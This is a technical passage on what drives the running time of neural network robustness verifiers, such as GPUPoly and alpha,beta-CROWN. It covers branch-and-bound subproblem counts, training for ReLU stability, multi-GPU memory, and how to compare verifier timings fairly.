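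Early stopping probably explains most of the difference in speed-up between standard and DiffAI training. The speed-ups on the three DiffAI networks are about 10 to 70 times larger than those on the other three. DeepPoly completes every pass, so it gains nothing from neurons that are easy to settle. Most of this extra speed comes from the algorithm, so a CPU verifier with the same stopping rule could gain much of it too.

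The residual networks give a cleaner comparison, because the same architecture was trained in two ways. The PGD networks had ordinary adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network but isn't designed to give provable bounds. All these runs used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Classified correctly | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
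| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The median verification time for ResNet18 was about 23,500 times longer with PGD training than with DiffAI training, although the program, GPU and number of neurons were the same. The ε for the DiffAI network was also about 16 times larger, which would normally make verification harder. Complete backward passes through the two networks would take about the same time, so nearly all of the difference must come from the rows GPUPoly dropped. The DiffAI network was much less accurate, classifying 372 images correctly compared with 823 for the PGD network.

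The 34.5 milliseconds quoted at the start of the report is therefore a typical time for an easy network, and because it is a median, it doesn't show how long the slow cases take. The plotted times for the DiffAI version of ResNet34 extend to about 16 seconds, more than 400 times the median. Those for the DiffAI version of ResNet18 extend to about 7 seconds, still far below the 397 seconds of the PGD version.

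### Patches in auto_LiRPA

GPUPoly is a specialised program written in C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that has won the annual competition several times, instead uses auto_LiRPA, a bound propagation library written in PyTorch. One advantage of PyTorch, according to *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), is that it computes gradients automatically. α-CROWN needs gradients to search for good slopes, and adding them to GPUPoly would take manual work.

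Müller and colleagues argued that standard GPU implementations had memory problems because frameworks such as PyTorch couldn't exploit the sparsity of backward bounds. That may not hold for later versions. The change log of auto_LiRPA (2020) lists a memory-efficient GPU implementation of backward bounds for convolutional layers, added in October 2020, but gives no figures for the memory saved.

Like GPUPoly's, the layout stores a small patch of coefficients for each neuron. MathWorks, whose software offers an interface to α,β-CROWN, documents a setting with two values. The default, "patches", is efficient but may not support every architecture, while "matrix" is slow but supports more architectures.

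Patches require each neuron to depend on a rectangular window of the earlier layer, so they do not suit fully connected layers, which have no such window. They also lose their advantage as the receptive field grows. With padding, a patch can become larger than a full matrix row because part of it lies outside the image. After seven padded 3 × 3 convolutions on an 8 × 8 grid, a patch has 15 × 15 = 225 positions per channel, while the full row has 64, so a program has good reason to switch to a full matrix.

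Even with a compact layout, a GPU may not have enough work to do. Xu and colleagues measured how much batching speeds up a complete verifier that can bound many subproblems of one question at once. They used small CIFAR-10 convolutional networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs and a GTX 1080 Ti GPU. On the easiest set of questions, bounding subproblems in batches of 400 instead of one at a time cut the average time from 94 seconds to 12. Across all five sets, batching made the verifier about 2 to 9 times faster. The smallest gains were on sets where some runs reached the one-hour time limit, which reduces the measured difference.

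Xu and colleagues also ran their verifier without a GPU. It was much slower, even on eight CPU cores, but on a single core it still clearly beat an older verifier that solved a linear program for each subproblem. As with GPUPoly, part of the advantage came from the method and would remain on a CPU.

### Splitting the work across several GPUs

One remedy for running out of memory on a GPU is to add another GPU. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced the auto_LiRPA library and lists support for several GPUs among its features. The library's change log describes this feature as a way to scale up training. In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead studied how to run a single verification task that is too large for one GPU. They adapted two techniques from large-model training and tested them on pairs of A40 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory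 each.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weight matrices and the coefficient matrices between the GPUs. On a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. In deeper networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin avoided extra communication between the GPUs by using intervals to compute some intermediate bounds, which caused the large loss of precision described in the first section.

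Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs. Each GPU collects the missing part of a layer's weight matrix just before computing that layer, then discards the full matrix right after. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. On a network with eight layers of 4,096 neurons, peak memory per GPU fell from 16.7 to 10.2 gigabytes, or 39%.

This saves less memory than tensor parallelism because every GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. Suppose a network has d weight matrices of equal size, and C coefficient matrices of that size are in memory. One GPU needs room for d + C matrices. With P GPUs, each needs room for d/P + 1 + C, where the 1 is the weight matrix currently in use. For d = 4 and C = 1, using two GPUs reduces the requirement per GPU from five matrices to four, and adding more GPUs cannot bring it below two. The measured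 savings were larger than this model predicts, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute partly to overheads in the single-GPU run.

On convolutional networks, dividing the weights saved almost no memory. For a medium-sized residual network that classifies CIFAR-100 images, peak memory fell from 960 to 930 megabytes per GPU. For a larger one, it rose slightly, from 4,611 to 4,642 megabytes. The larger network's weights take up only about 95 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN take up more than 4 gigabytes.

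The slopes need so much memory because each neuron being bounded can have its own set of slopes for the ReLUs before it. With 10,000 neurons in one layer and 10,000 unstable ReLUs in an earlier one, that makes 100 million slopes, or 400 megabytes. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* documents a setting that makes all the neurons in a layer share one set. This would reduce the 400 megabytes to 40 kilobytes, but it makes the bounds slightly looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes between GPUs instead. Their experiments measured memory, and they leave faster verification to future work.

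Memory is also a concern on CPUs. The developers of nnenum, a complete verifier that runs on a CPU, report in the 2026 competition that they reduced its memory use for sparse operations such as convolutions, though they give no figures. Ladner and colleagues ran nnenum on a machine with 256 gigabytes of main memory and no GPU. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with a 24-gigabyte A10G GPU. Agate, one of these ten, needed smaller batches on benchmarks with large networks, which reduces memory use but can leave more of the GPU idle.

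## Why networks of the same size can take very different times

The two versions of ResNet18 in the previous section were the same size but took GPUPoly very different times, although it makes only a single attempt at bounding the network for each question. A complete verifier may bound the network millions of times for one question, which adds another source of variation. Roughly,

running time ≈ number of subproblems × time to bound each one.

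Network size and sparsity largely determine the time per subproblem, and the earlier sections explained how to estimate it. The number of subproblems depends on the unstable neurons, the training method, ε, and the input's distance from a decision boundary, where the network's answer changes.

### Counting subproblems

Branch and bound starts by computing a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is positive. It bounds both, discards any it can prove, and splits the rest again.

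In the worst case, no bound succeeds until the verifier has split all k unstable neurons, which produces 2^k final subproblems and takes 2^(k+1) − 1 bounds in total. At one millisecond per bound, 10 unstable neurons take 2 seconds, 20 take 35 minutes and 30 take 25 days. Making ten ReLUs stable divides the worst-case number of subproblems by 1,024. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which U unstable neurons with K linear pieces each can produce K^U subproblems.

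When a bound proves a subproblem early in the search, the verifier can skip every subproblem below it. With 20 unstable neurons, proving one subproblem after three splits avoids computing up to 262,142 further bounds.

A small network from Zhou and colleagues, with a different property to prove, shows how much the search can vary. The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the network computes

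- z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, which lies between −2 and 22
- z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, which lies between −13 and 5
- y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Suppose the property is y > −2.5. It is true, because the smallest value of y is −1, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Both neurons are unstable, and backward bound propagation gives

y ≥ z₁ − 5(z₂ + 13)/18 ≥ −3.17,

which is too loose, so the verifier has to split.

If the verifier splits on z₂, it settles the question after computing three bounds in total. Where z₂ ≤ 0, y equals ReLU(z₁), which is at least z₁ and so at least −2. Where z₂ ≥ 0, y is at least z₁ − z₂ = −4x₁ − 6x₂ + 13, which is at least −1.

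Splitting on z₁ first takes longer. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the bound stays at −3.17, because the lower line for that ReLU was already z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, y equals −ReLU(z₂), and the bound drops to −5 because the calculation still covers inputs where z₁ is positive. The verifier then has to split both subproblems on z₂, so it computes seven bounds in total.

Even then, the subproblem with z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 has a bound of −5. No input satisfies both conditions, but ordinary bound propagation can't detect this. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound is incomplete if it relies on such bounds alone. When the list of unsettled subproblems grows too long, their verifier uses linear programs, which can detect impossible combinations.

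A tighter bound avoids both the extra splits and the linear program. The condition z₁ ≤ 0 means x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1, and since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. Over this smaller box z₂ is at most −2.71, so the second ReLU is stable too and y is zero, which proves the subproblem.

| Search | Bounds computed |
|---|---|
| Split z₁ first | 7, plus a linear program |
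| Split z₁ first, then shrink the input box | 5 |
| Split z₂ first | 3 |

Choosing a good split also takes time. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a lookahead step to the verifier Marabou. On a benchmark of 235 questions, this raised the number solved from 30 to 47 with one splitting rule, and the average time on solved questions fell from 29.0 to 3.7 seconds. With another rule, the number solved rose from 19 to 24, but the average time rose from 0.5 to 3.0 seconds. The averages cover different sets of questions because each includes only those solved. The paper also examines two questions in more detail. The lookahead took up most of the time on the easy one but only a small part on the hard one, where the better splits made solving much faster.

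### ε and the distance to a decision boundary

The same example shows why a property is harder to verify when it is close to being false. If the limit is −3.5 instead of −2.5, the first bound of −3.17 proves the property without any splits. If the limit is −0.5, the property is false, and testing the corner (2, 1) refutes it. The verifier has to search only when the limit lies between the first bound and the true minimum.

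For an image classifier, the limit is a margin of zero between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. Raising ε lowers both the true minimum margin and the verifier's bound on it, and usually makes more neurons unstable. A small ε therefore tends to make the property easy to prove, while a large ε makes it easy to refute if an attack finds a counterexample. The hard cases lie in between, and the designers of one competition benchmark deliberately looked for them, according to *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025).

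*FocusBranch* (2026) shows how quickly a verifier can reach its limit as the perturbation grows. Here ε is the number of pixels that may change, each by any amount. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, the verifier settled 99.8% of the candidate questions at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. The drop might have been steeper with the same networks throughout, because the largest network and a CIFAR-10 network were tested only at three pixels.

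The prediction margin, the gap between the two highest class scores on the unchanged image, gives a quick estimate of the image's distance from the boundary. Kaulen and colleagues found that this margin helped predict timeouts for the verifier VeriNet but mattered less for α,β-CROWN. They suggest that the margin left after a strong attack gives the same information more accurately, and VeriNet's attack is relatively weak.

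*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tested many measures of difficulty on generated networks. An estimate of the smallest margin in the region was more closely tied to whether verification succeeded than the number of layers or the total number of nonlinear units. The paper uses the smallest margin rather than the average because one small part of the region with a low margin can make the whole region hard to verify.

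### Training networks that are easier to verify

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, argue that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. They therefore added a penalty for unstable neurons to the training objective. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

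−tanh(1 + u·l).

The penalty is almost 1 if a neuron's input can range from −2 to 3, and almost −1 if it can only range from 2 to 3, which makes the neuron stable. The penalty is a smooth function, so training can reduce it by gradient descent.

The table shows their results for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one change to the row above. The verifier solved mixed-integer linear programs, which use a yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU.

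| Training | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.0% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on large weights | 82.2% | 22.0 s |
| Removal of small weights | 89.1% | 11.7 s |
| Replacement of some ReLUs with linear functions | 91.6% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on unstable neurons | 94.3% | 0.49 s |

The last change made verification 13 times faster. Across all the datasets and values of ε, this penalty sped it up by 4 to 13 times. Accuracy on unchanged images fell slightly over the first four rows, from 99.17% to 98.94%.

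The 135-fold drop between the first two rows is misleading because the first network had a limit of one hour per image and the others had two minutes. With a two-minute limit, the first network's average time could not have exceeded 120 seconds, so the drop would have been at most 5.5-fold. Xiao and colleagues also tested the first network on only 100 images, because the full set of 10,000 would have taken too long.

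Removing weights helps this verifier more than it would help backward bound propagation, where nonzero entries soon replace the zeros. This verifier uses a mixed-integer program, which has separate constraints for each layer, so the constraints stay sparse.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) follows the same approach. It reports that its method produced a higher share of stable neurons than other training methods, and generally shorter average verification times with timeouts included. Accuracy under attack was comparable to ordinary adversarial training. With ordinary adversarial training, the verifier could prove a smaller share of questions as ε grew.

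A verifier can also make better use of stable neurons without changing the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method that looks for neurons that are unstable over the whole region but stable within a subproblem, as z₂ is in the example once z₁ ≤ 0.

Stable neurons reduce the time per subproblem as well as the number of subproblems. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues check for stable ReLUs at every step of the backward pass and use them to simplify the coefficient matrix without losing precision.

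### One pair of verifiers, several speed-ups

When two verifiers differ in both the number of subproblems and the time for each, the speed-up of one over the other varies between sets of questions. On three CIFAR-10 networks, Base, Wide and Deep, Xu and colleagues reported in 2020 that their verifier was about 10, 4 and 20 times faster, respectively, than the best verifier based on linear programs. Both tools are now mainly of historical interest, but the published averages include subproblem counts, which show where the different speed-ups came from.

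| Questions | Linear programs: time | Subproblems | Xu and colleagues: time | Subproblems | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 207 s | 269 | 11.9 s | 2,589 | 17 |
| Base, medium | 638 s | 546 | 42.0 s | 9,233 | 15 |
| Base, hard | 1,255 s | 968 | 634 s | 96,755 | 2 |
| Wide | 1,642 s | 389 | 375 s | 53,481 | 4 |
| Deep | 1,846 s | 196 | 81.6 s | 1,439 | 23 |

Xu and colleagues' verifier always needed more subproblems but spent far less time on each. On the hard Base questions, it took about 1/200 of the time per subproblem but needed 100 times as many, for a speed-up of 2. On Deep, it took about 1/170 of the time per subproblem and needed only seven times as many, for a speed-up of 23.

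Network size explains little of this variation. The three Base rows are for the same network, yet the newer verifier took 53 times longer on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Base and Deep have similar numbers of ReLUs (3,172 and 3,756).

The labels "easy" and "hard" also depend on one earlier verifier, which solved the easy questions within 800 seconds and needed more than 2,400 seconds for the hard ones. The averages are imprecise too, because the verifier based on linear programs reached the one-hour limit on 16% to 19% of the questions in the last three rows.

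### Fewer subproblems can take more time

A verifier can reduce the number of subproblems by computing tighter bounds for each, but this may take more time than it saves. Most verifiers therefore compute the intermediate bounds once and reuse them in every subproblem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Keeping the old formulas and substituting a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

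The Clip-and-Verify method has two levels. The faster one shrinks the input box, as in the worked example. The more thorough one also uses the constraints to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. The researchers added both levels to α,β-CROWN and tested them on benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region instead of the neurons, an approach that works well for networks with few inputs. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural network controllers, and nn4sys concerns networks used inside computer systems.

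| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| | Smaller input box | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| | Tighter neuron bounds | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| | Smaller input box | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| | Tighter neuron bounds | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

All three methods verified the same number of properties on each benchmark. On lsnc, the thorough version of clipping needed 27 times fewer subproblems than α,β-CROWN without clipping but was only 1.4 times faster. On nn4sys, it needed half as many subproblems but took 1.8 times as long.

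The times without clipping may come from a different machine. For acasxu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the main results give 281 seconds without clipping, but a breakdown by question in the appendix adds up to about 160 seconds, although the subproblem counts agree. Comparing the two clipping versions avoids this problem. On the nn4sys benchmark, the more thorough version had 7% fewer subproblems than the other but took 2.4 times as long.

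The acasxu breakdown also shows that the benefit depends on the question. On the easier questions, the thorough version halved the average number of subproblems, but the time rose slightly, from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. On one hard question, it cut the subproblems from 5.5 million to 112,000 and the time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. α,β-CROWN could not solve another question within the time limit, but the thorough version solved it in 6.9 seconds.

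In a further test on a CIFAR-10 network, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of neurons whose bounds the verifier tightened in each layer:

| Neurons tightened per layer | Images proved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

Tightening the bounds on every neuron reduced the number of subproblems by 69% but nearly doubled the running time, because the average time per subproblem rose from 0.7 to 4.4 milliseconds. When the bounds on 20 neurons per layer were tightened, the verifier verified two more images in almost the same average time.

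On other problems, the thorough version of clipping is clearly worth the extra computation. For one drone controller, it needed 1.1 billion subproblems and 22 hours, compared with 2.6 billion subproblems and 58 hours for the less thorough version. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days.

### Stopping runs that are unlikely to finish

Many runs of a complete verifier end at the time limit without an answer. Kaulen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such runs early. Every ten seconds, the classifier uses the state of the search to predict whether the verifier will finish within ten minutes. If it is more than 99% confident that the verifier won't finish in time, it stops the run and records "unknown".

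They tested this on α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and a third verifier, Oval, using up to 11 benchmarks. It cut total running time by 64% on average and lost few answers. On one benchmark, α,β-CROWN's total fell from 51.7 GPU hours to 2.5, and it solved 192 questions instead of 193. The worst loss was 10 of 979 solved questions, on a benchmark where the full runs took only 1.3 hours, so there was little time to save.

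Lowering the confidence threshold to 50% saves more time but leaves more questions unsolved. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's total running time fell from 24.7 hours to 1.0 hour, but it solved 18 fewer of the 361 questions.

These savings come from a simulation on completed runs and exclude the time spent collecting training data. The classifier needs full-length runs for each combination of verifier and benchmark, so the method saves time overall only when many more questions remain.

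The most useful predictors that a run would not finish in time were mostly features of the search, such as the number of subproblems so far and the current lower bound. The number of unstable neurons helped little. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this is because that number limits how deep the search can go, and the verifiers ran out of time before reaching that depth. Each classifier also covered only one network, so the result doesn't contradict the large differences that Xiao and colleagues found between networks.

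Predicting the running time was harder. Predictions made ten seconds into α,β-CROWN's search ranked the remaining questions by running time almost perfectly on two small fully connected networks, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. On most other benchmarks the correlations were between about 0.6 and 0.8, and Kaulen and colleagues judged the predictions too unreliable to use in practice.

### What to record beside network size

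A running time for a complete verifier is much easier to interpret alongside these details:

- The number of unstable neurons before any splitting, and the method used to bound them. In the third layer of MNIST networks, Xiao and colleagues found that simple intervals overestimated the number by 128.5%, compared with less than 36.8% for a tighter interval method.
- The value of ε and the norm. An ε of 3 means three pixels in *FocusBranch* but would cover every possible image under the ℓ∞ norm if pixel values run from 0 to 1.
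- The training method, including the ε used in training and any penalty or pruning meant to make verification easier.
- The number of subproblems, including those from runs that timed out, and whether the count includes intermediate subproblems or only final ones. In the worked example, the same search has seven subproblems by the first count and four by the second.

Dividing the running time by the number of subproblems shows whether a verifier is faster because it searches fewer subproblems or because it bounds each one more quickly.

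## Making two verifiers' runs comparable

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) points out that the field has no agreed protocol for evaluating verifiers. Researchers choose their own networks, machines, settings and baselines (the older programs they compare against), and any of these choices can produce a speed-up even if the algorithm is no better. Readers can find signs of most of these choices in the results table.

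### The question

Both verifiers need the same network, images, norm, ε and target classes. They should also do the same task, either a single decision or a search for the certified radius.

Converting a network for another program often introduces mistakes. Many programs rescale pixels before the first layer, for example by dividing them by 0.25. A change of 0.03 in the original pixel then becomes a change of 0.12. If one verifier applies ε = 0.03 before the rescaling and the other applies it afterwards, the second checks a range only a quarter as wide for each pixel, so it will probably finish sooner and prove more images robust.

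Two checks catch most of these errors. Both programs should classify the same number of images correctly before any perturbation, and no certified radius should exceed the size of a change known to alter the network's answer on the same image. Boopathy and colleagues' results for their four-layer MNIST network with five filters are consistent with the second check, since the average certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.0491 and the average change found by an attack is 0.1488.

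The verifiers' average running times should also cover the same questions. König tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each. On 2,500 questions about MNIST networks with ReLUs, at least one of the five CPU verifiers solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42 of them. If each average includes only the questions that verifier solved, the averages cover largely different questions. A table that lists average times for verifiers that solved very different numbers of questions may have this problem.

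### The tightness of the answer

Comparing only running times can mislead, because a verifier can be fast by proving very little. Global-Lips is an extreme example in Boopathy and colleagues' tables. It bounds how much each layer can amplify a change and multiplies those bounds together. On the same four-layer network, it took 0.0001 seconds per image, about 23,000 times faster than CNN-Cert's 2.33 seconds. However, its certified radius was 0.0002, compared with 0.0491 for CNN-Cert.

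The clearest way to separate speed from tightness is to give both programs the same relaxation, so that they compute the same bounds. Boopathy and colleagues did this in the test described earlier, where CNN-Cert and CROWN certified almost identical radii on an eight-layer MNIST network.

| Lines around each ReLU | Norm | Certified radius | CNN-Cert | CROWN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | ℓ∞ | 0.0203 | 18.3 s | 45.9 s | 2.5 |
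| | ℓ2 | 0.0735 | 18.3 s | 47.4 s | 2.6 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.1284 | 18.4 s | 112.3 s | 6.1 |
| Chosen separately | ℓ∞ | 0.0237 | 18.3 s | 208.2 s | 11.4 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0877 | 18.2 s | 208.2 s | 11.4 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.1541 | 18.5 s | 126.6 s | 6.8 |

Equal tightness alone doesn't make a comparison fair, since the speed-up ranges from 2.5 to 11.4 on a single network. The first three CROWN times match Fast-Lin's times in another table to the hundredth of a second. They are almost certainly the same runs, since CROWN with parallel lines computes the same bounds as Fast-Lin. In that table, CNN-Cert took 13 to 14 seconds instead of 18, so the same three baseline runs give speed-ups of 3.4, 3.4 and 8.8.

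On a network with tanh activations, the programs used different lines to bound the activation function. CNN-Cert was 11 times faster for the ℓ2 norm and certified a radius 3.4 times larger, so the speed-up alone understates the difference. When two verifiers can't share a relaxation, both can attempt the same questions at a fixed ε, and the table can list the number each proved beside its running time.

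### Hardware and thread count

The simplest control is to run both programs on the same machine with the same number of threads. This is impossible when one needs a GPU and the other can't use one. König explains that such comparisons are hard to make fair because a GPU verifier uses the whole GPU for one question, whereas a CPU verifier can work on a different question on each core, and because GPU time usually costs more.

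Suppose a CPU verifier needs 60 seconds per question on one core and a GPU verifier needs 10. The GPU verifier answers a single question six times faster. But with 160 questions, a 16-core machine can run 16 at a time and finish in 600 seconds, if the cores don't slow one another down, while the GPU takes 1,600 seconds. König therefore analysed CPU and GPU verifiers together and separately.

The number of threads is easy to overlook because libraries such as NumPy may use every core by default. Dividing CPU time by wall-clock time (elapsed real time) gives the average number of busy cores. For example, a run that uses 80 seconds of CPU time in 10 seconds of wall-clock time keeps eight cores busy on average.

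A hardware mismatch tends to produce a similar speed-up on every network, including those where the new algorithm should have no advantage.

### Numerical precision and soundness

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between soundness in theory and soundness in programs that use standard floating-point arithmetic. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart, so if two class scores are near 10, a lower bound of 0.000001 on their difference could be entirely due to rounding.

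Ignoring rounding errors distorts a comparison because it saves a verifier time and can let it count images as verified when their proofs are invalid. GPUPoly's precautions against these errors more than double its number of arithmetic operations.

The clearest sign of a problem with the comparison is that one verifier proves a property and the other refutes it. König notes that even leading verifiers sometimes give different results for the same question. Running the network on the supposed counterexample usually shows which result is right, but some verifiers return counterexamples only if the user asks for them.

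Two verifiers with the same weakness may give the same wrong answer, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. A useful extra test is to record the bound behind each proof and use 64-bit arithmetic to rerun the cases where the bound was barely sufficient. Rerunning the whole experiment in 64-bit could change the ranking, because the slowdown depends on the hardware. A V100 GPU does 64-bit arithmetic at about half its 32-bit speed, while many consumer GPUs do it at 1/32 or 1/64 of theirs. A results table should therefore state the precision and whether each verifier guards against rounding errors.

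### Start-up and compilation

Some Python programs compile their main loops into machine code the first time those loops run. If the timer includes that first run, the compilation time is averaged over all the images in the test. CNN-Cert compiles this way, using numba, and Boopathy and colleagues published times for the four-layer network with both 10 and 100 images. In the table below, the gap is the ℓ∞ time minus the average of the other two times.

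| Images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Gap per image | Gap over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.33 s | 0.88 s | 0.86 s | 1.46 s | 14.6 s |
| 100 | 0.98 s | 0.85 s | 0.83 s | 0.14 s | 14 s |

The norm changes only the final step of each backward pass, where the program turns coefficients into a number, so it can't explain why one norm took more than twice as long as the others. A one-off delay of about 14 seconds in the ℓ∞ run is consistent with the times in both rows.

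The ℓ∞ times give nearly the same answer by themselves. If each image takes a seconds and the one-off work takes C seconds, then a + C/10 = 2.33 and a + C/100 = 0.98, so C = 15 and a = 0.83. This value of a is close to the times for the other two norms.

Compilation by numba probably caused the delay, but this is an inference, since the published tables don't separate compilation time from verification time. Compilation would also explain why the delay appears in the first row of the main timing table, if the program ran the networks in the order the table lists them.

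Fast-Lin with full matrices took 9.03 seconds, so removing the one-off cost raises CNN-Cert's speed-up in that row from 3.9 to about 10, close to the 10.5 reported for each of the other norms. Its speed-up over the sparse version of Fast-Lin rises from 1.9 to about 5.

The ℓ∞ runs on three other networks had extra delays of about 27 to 39 seconds over ten images, too long for the same compilation step to explain. On one of these networks, the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with five filters, Fast-Lin's time also more than doubled, so something else, perhaps another job on the same machine, probably slowed both programs.

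Whether to include compilation time depends on how someone will use the verifier. For one image, CNN-Cert would take about 15.5 seconds and Fast-Lin about 9. For two or more images, CNN-Cert would take less time in total, and over 10,000 images compilation would add only about 1.5 milliseconds per image. The usual solution is to run one image before starting the timer and report its time separately. The annual competition estimates start-up overhead for each tool, as the next section describes.

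Compilation doesn't explain all the differences between the tables. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 times for this four-layer network are about 0.9 seconds in the main table, but 1.2 to 1.7 seconds in two other tables. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 and eight-layer MNIST networks show a similar pattern, with the longer times about 1.3 to 1.4 times the shorter ones. Boopathy and colleagues released two versions of CNN-Cert, one for networks with only convolutions and pooling and a more general one that also handles residual networks. The longer times appear in tables that include general networks, so they may come from the general version.

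The instructions also include a sample log for a small residual network. The paper reports the same certified radius as the log, 0.0183, but an average time of 2.26 seconds rather than 1.54. Matching radii are therefore poor evidence that two timings came from the same version and machine.

### Batch size and asynchronous GPU code

A table of GPU times should give the batch size, the time to get one answer and the average time per image. If a network is too large to run with the usual batch size, the verifier may switch to smaller batches, so the time can jump between two networks of similar size.

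An ordinary timer can also give the wrong running time for GPU code. The main program queues operations for the GPU and usually continues before the GPU has run them. Suppose the program takes 0.01 milliseconds to queue each of 100 operations, and the GPU takes 1 millisecond to run each one. A timer that stops once the last operation is queued shows about 1 millisecond, but the real time is about 100 milliseconds.

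If the timer stops before the GPU has finished, the measured times barely change with network size. Doubling the width multiplies the work of backward bound propagation by up to eight, so a large fully connected network should take noticeably longer. In a breakdown of the running time, a small step such as copying one number to main memory may appear to take nearly all of it, because the program waits there for the GPU to finish.

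The remedy is to make the program wait for the GPU immediately before each timer reading, at the start and at the end. In PyTorch, `torch.cuda.synchronize()` does this. Timing the whole process from outside also works if the program prints its answer before it exits. Complete verifiers are partly protected from this timing error because they usually have to read the bounds before deciding what to split next, which makes the program wait for the GPU.

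### Tuning effort and software version

Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and some also rely on solvers that have many more. König ran every verifier with its default settings, as an ordinary user might. In the annual competition, developers see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their programs and settings to them. Either approach is reasonable, but a comparison is unfair if the new method is tuned and the baseline is not.

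König, van Rijn and Hoos measured how much tuning alone can speed up a verifier. They tuned the mixed-integer solvers inside two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, using automated algorithm configuration, in which a program tries many combinations of settings and keeps those that work best. CPU time fell by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. A new verifier that is five times faster than an untuned baseline may therefore be no faster than the same baseline after tuning.

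In König's experiments, no single configuration worked well on every question. One configuration solved a question 500 times faster than the default settings did, but timed out on another that the default settings could solve. The researchers therefore built a portfolio, a set of configurations that complement one another.

α,β-CROWN also has many settings outside any mixed-integer solver. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos on configuring that verifier automatically. The gains for MIPVerify and Venus don't necessarily carry over to it, since it spends its time differently.

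When tuning is uneven, the new method often has a separate configuration for each benchmark, while the baseline has one default. The new method may also do well only on the benchmarks its developers used for tuning. In a fair comparison, both programs get the same amount of tuning and are tested on questions not used for tuning. If that takes too much time, both can run with their defaults.

A table of running times should identify each verifier's exact release as well as its settings, because two papers that report times for "α,β-CROWN" in different years may have used substantially different programs. Ladner and colleagues list seven earlier works behind the current α,β-CROWN, including its bound propagation library and later methods for tightening bounds.

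### Who wrote the baseline

Researchers sometimes have to reimplement a competing method because its code is unavailable or doesn't support their networks. They have less experience with the method than its inventors, and less reason to optimise it. For residual networks, the GPUPoly experiments described earlier used a reimplementation of CROWN-IBP that lacked batching and other optimisations of the original.

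CNN-Cert's comparison with linear programs has a related problem. One method that Boopathy and colleagues wanted to compare with had no released code, so they used a general solver to find the best bound the method could reach and called this baseline Dual-LP. The original method is an "anytime" algorithm, which means a user can stop it early and still get a valid but looser bound. Dual-LP's running time therefore does not measure how long the original method takes to produce a useful bound.

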